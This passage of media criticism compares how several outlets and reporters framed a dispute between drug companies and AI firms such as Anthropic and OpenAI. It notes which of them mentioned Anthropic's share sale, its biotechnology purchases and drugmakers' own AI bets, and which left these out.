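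金融界 included the partnerships, the Lilly–Nvidia laboratory and both companies' biotechnology purchases alongside Leiden's insult. It left out the share sale, though Anthropic had filed for it ten days earlier. Marcus, by contrast, tied the forecast to the share sale from his first sentence. He then introduced Ricks only as Lilly's chairman and chief executive with "a far more realistic view", and did not mention Lilly's own bets on AI there.

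The 东方财富网 headline says drug executives are "collectively" playing down the story, which sounds like a campaign, but the item quotes separate remarks by three people.

Kahan was more careful about Narasimhan. The article's introduction gives both of his positions, at Novartis and on Anthropic's board, but it still contrasts him with the leaders of Silicon Valley, which is odd because he helps oversee one of its best-known companies.

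Reports on business deals tend to frame the relationship between drugmakers and AI companies differently. A year before the dispute, Kell wrote about drugmakers "teaming up" with AI companies. On the drug industry, Kell quotes executives from Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Nvidia and a McKinsey consultant, but no independent scientist. Mills presents OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as competing with each other to move into science. That rivalry explains the purchases better than a fight with drugmakers would, but Mills doesn't discuss whether either company has a drug in human trials.

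*MIT Technology Review* came closest to combining the two frames in December. Its headline said AI was "hijacking the drug industry from the inside", and the article covered Anthropic's share sale, its purchases and Pfizer's own use of AI. Newsroom America's summary of the article returned to two opposing sides, with a headline that contrasted Pfizer's gradual approach with Anthropic's fast cures.
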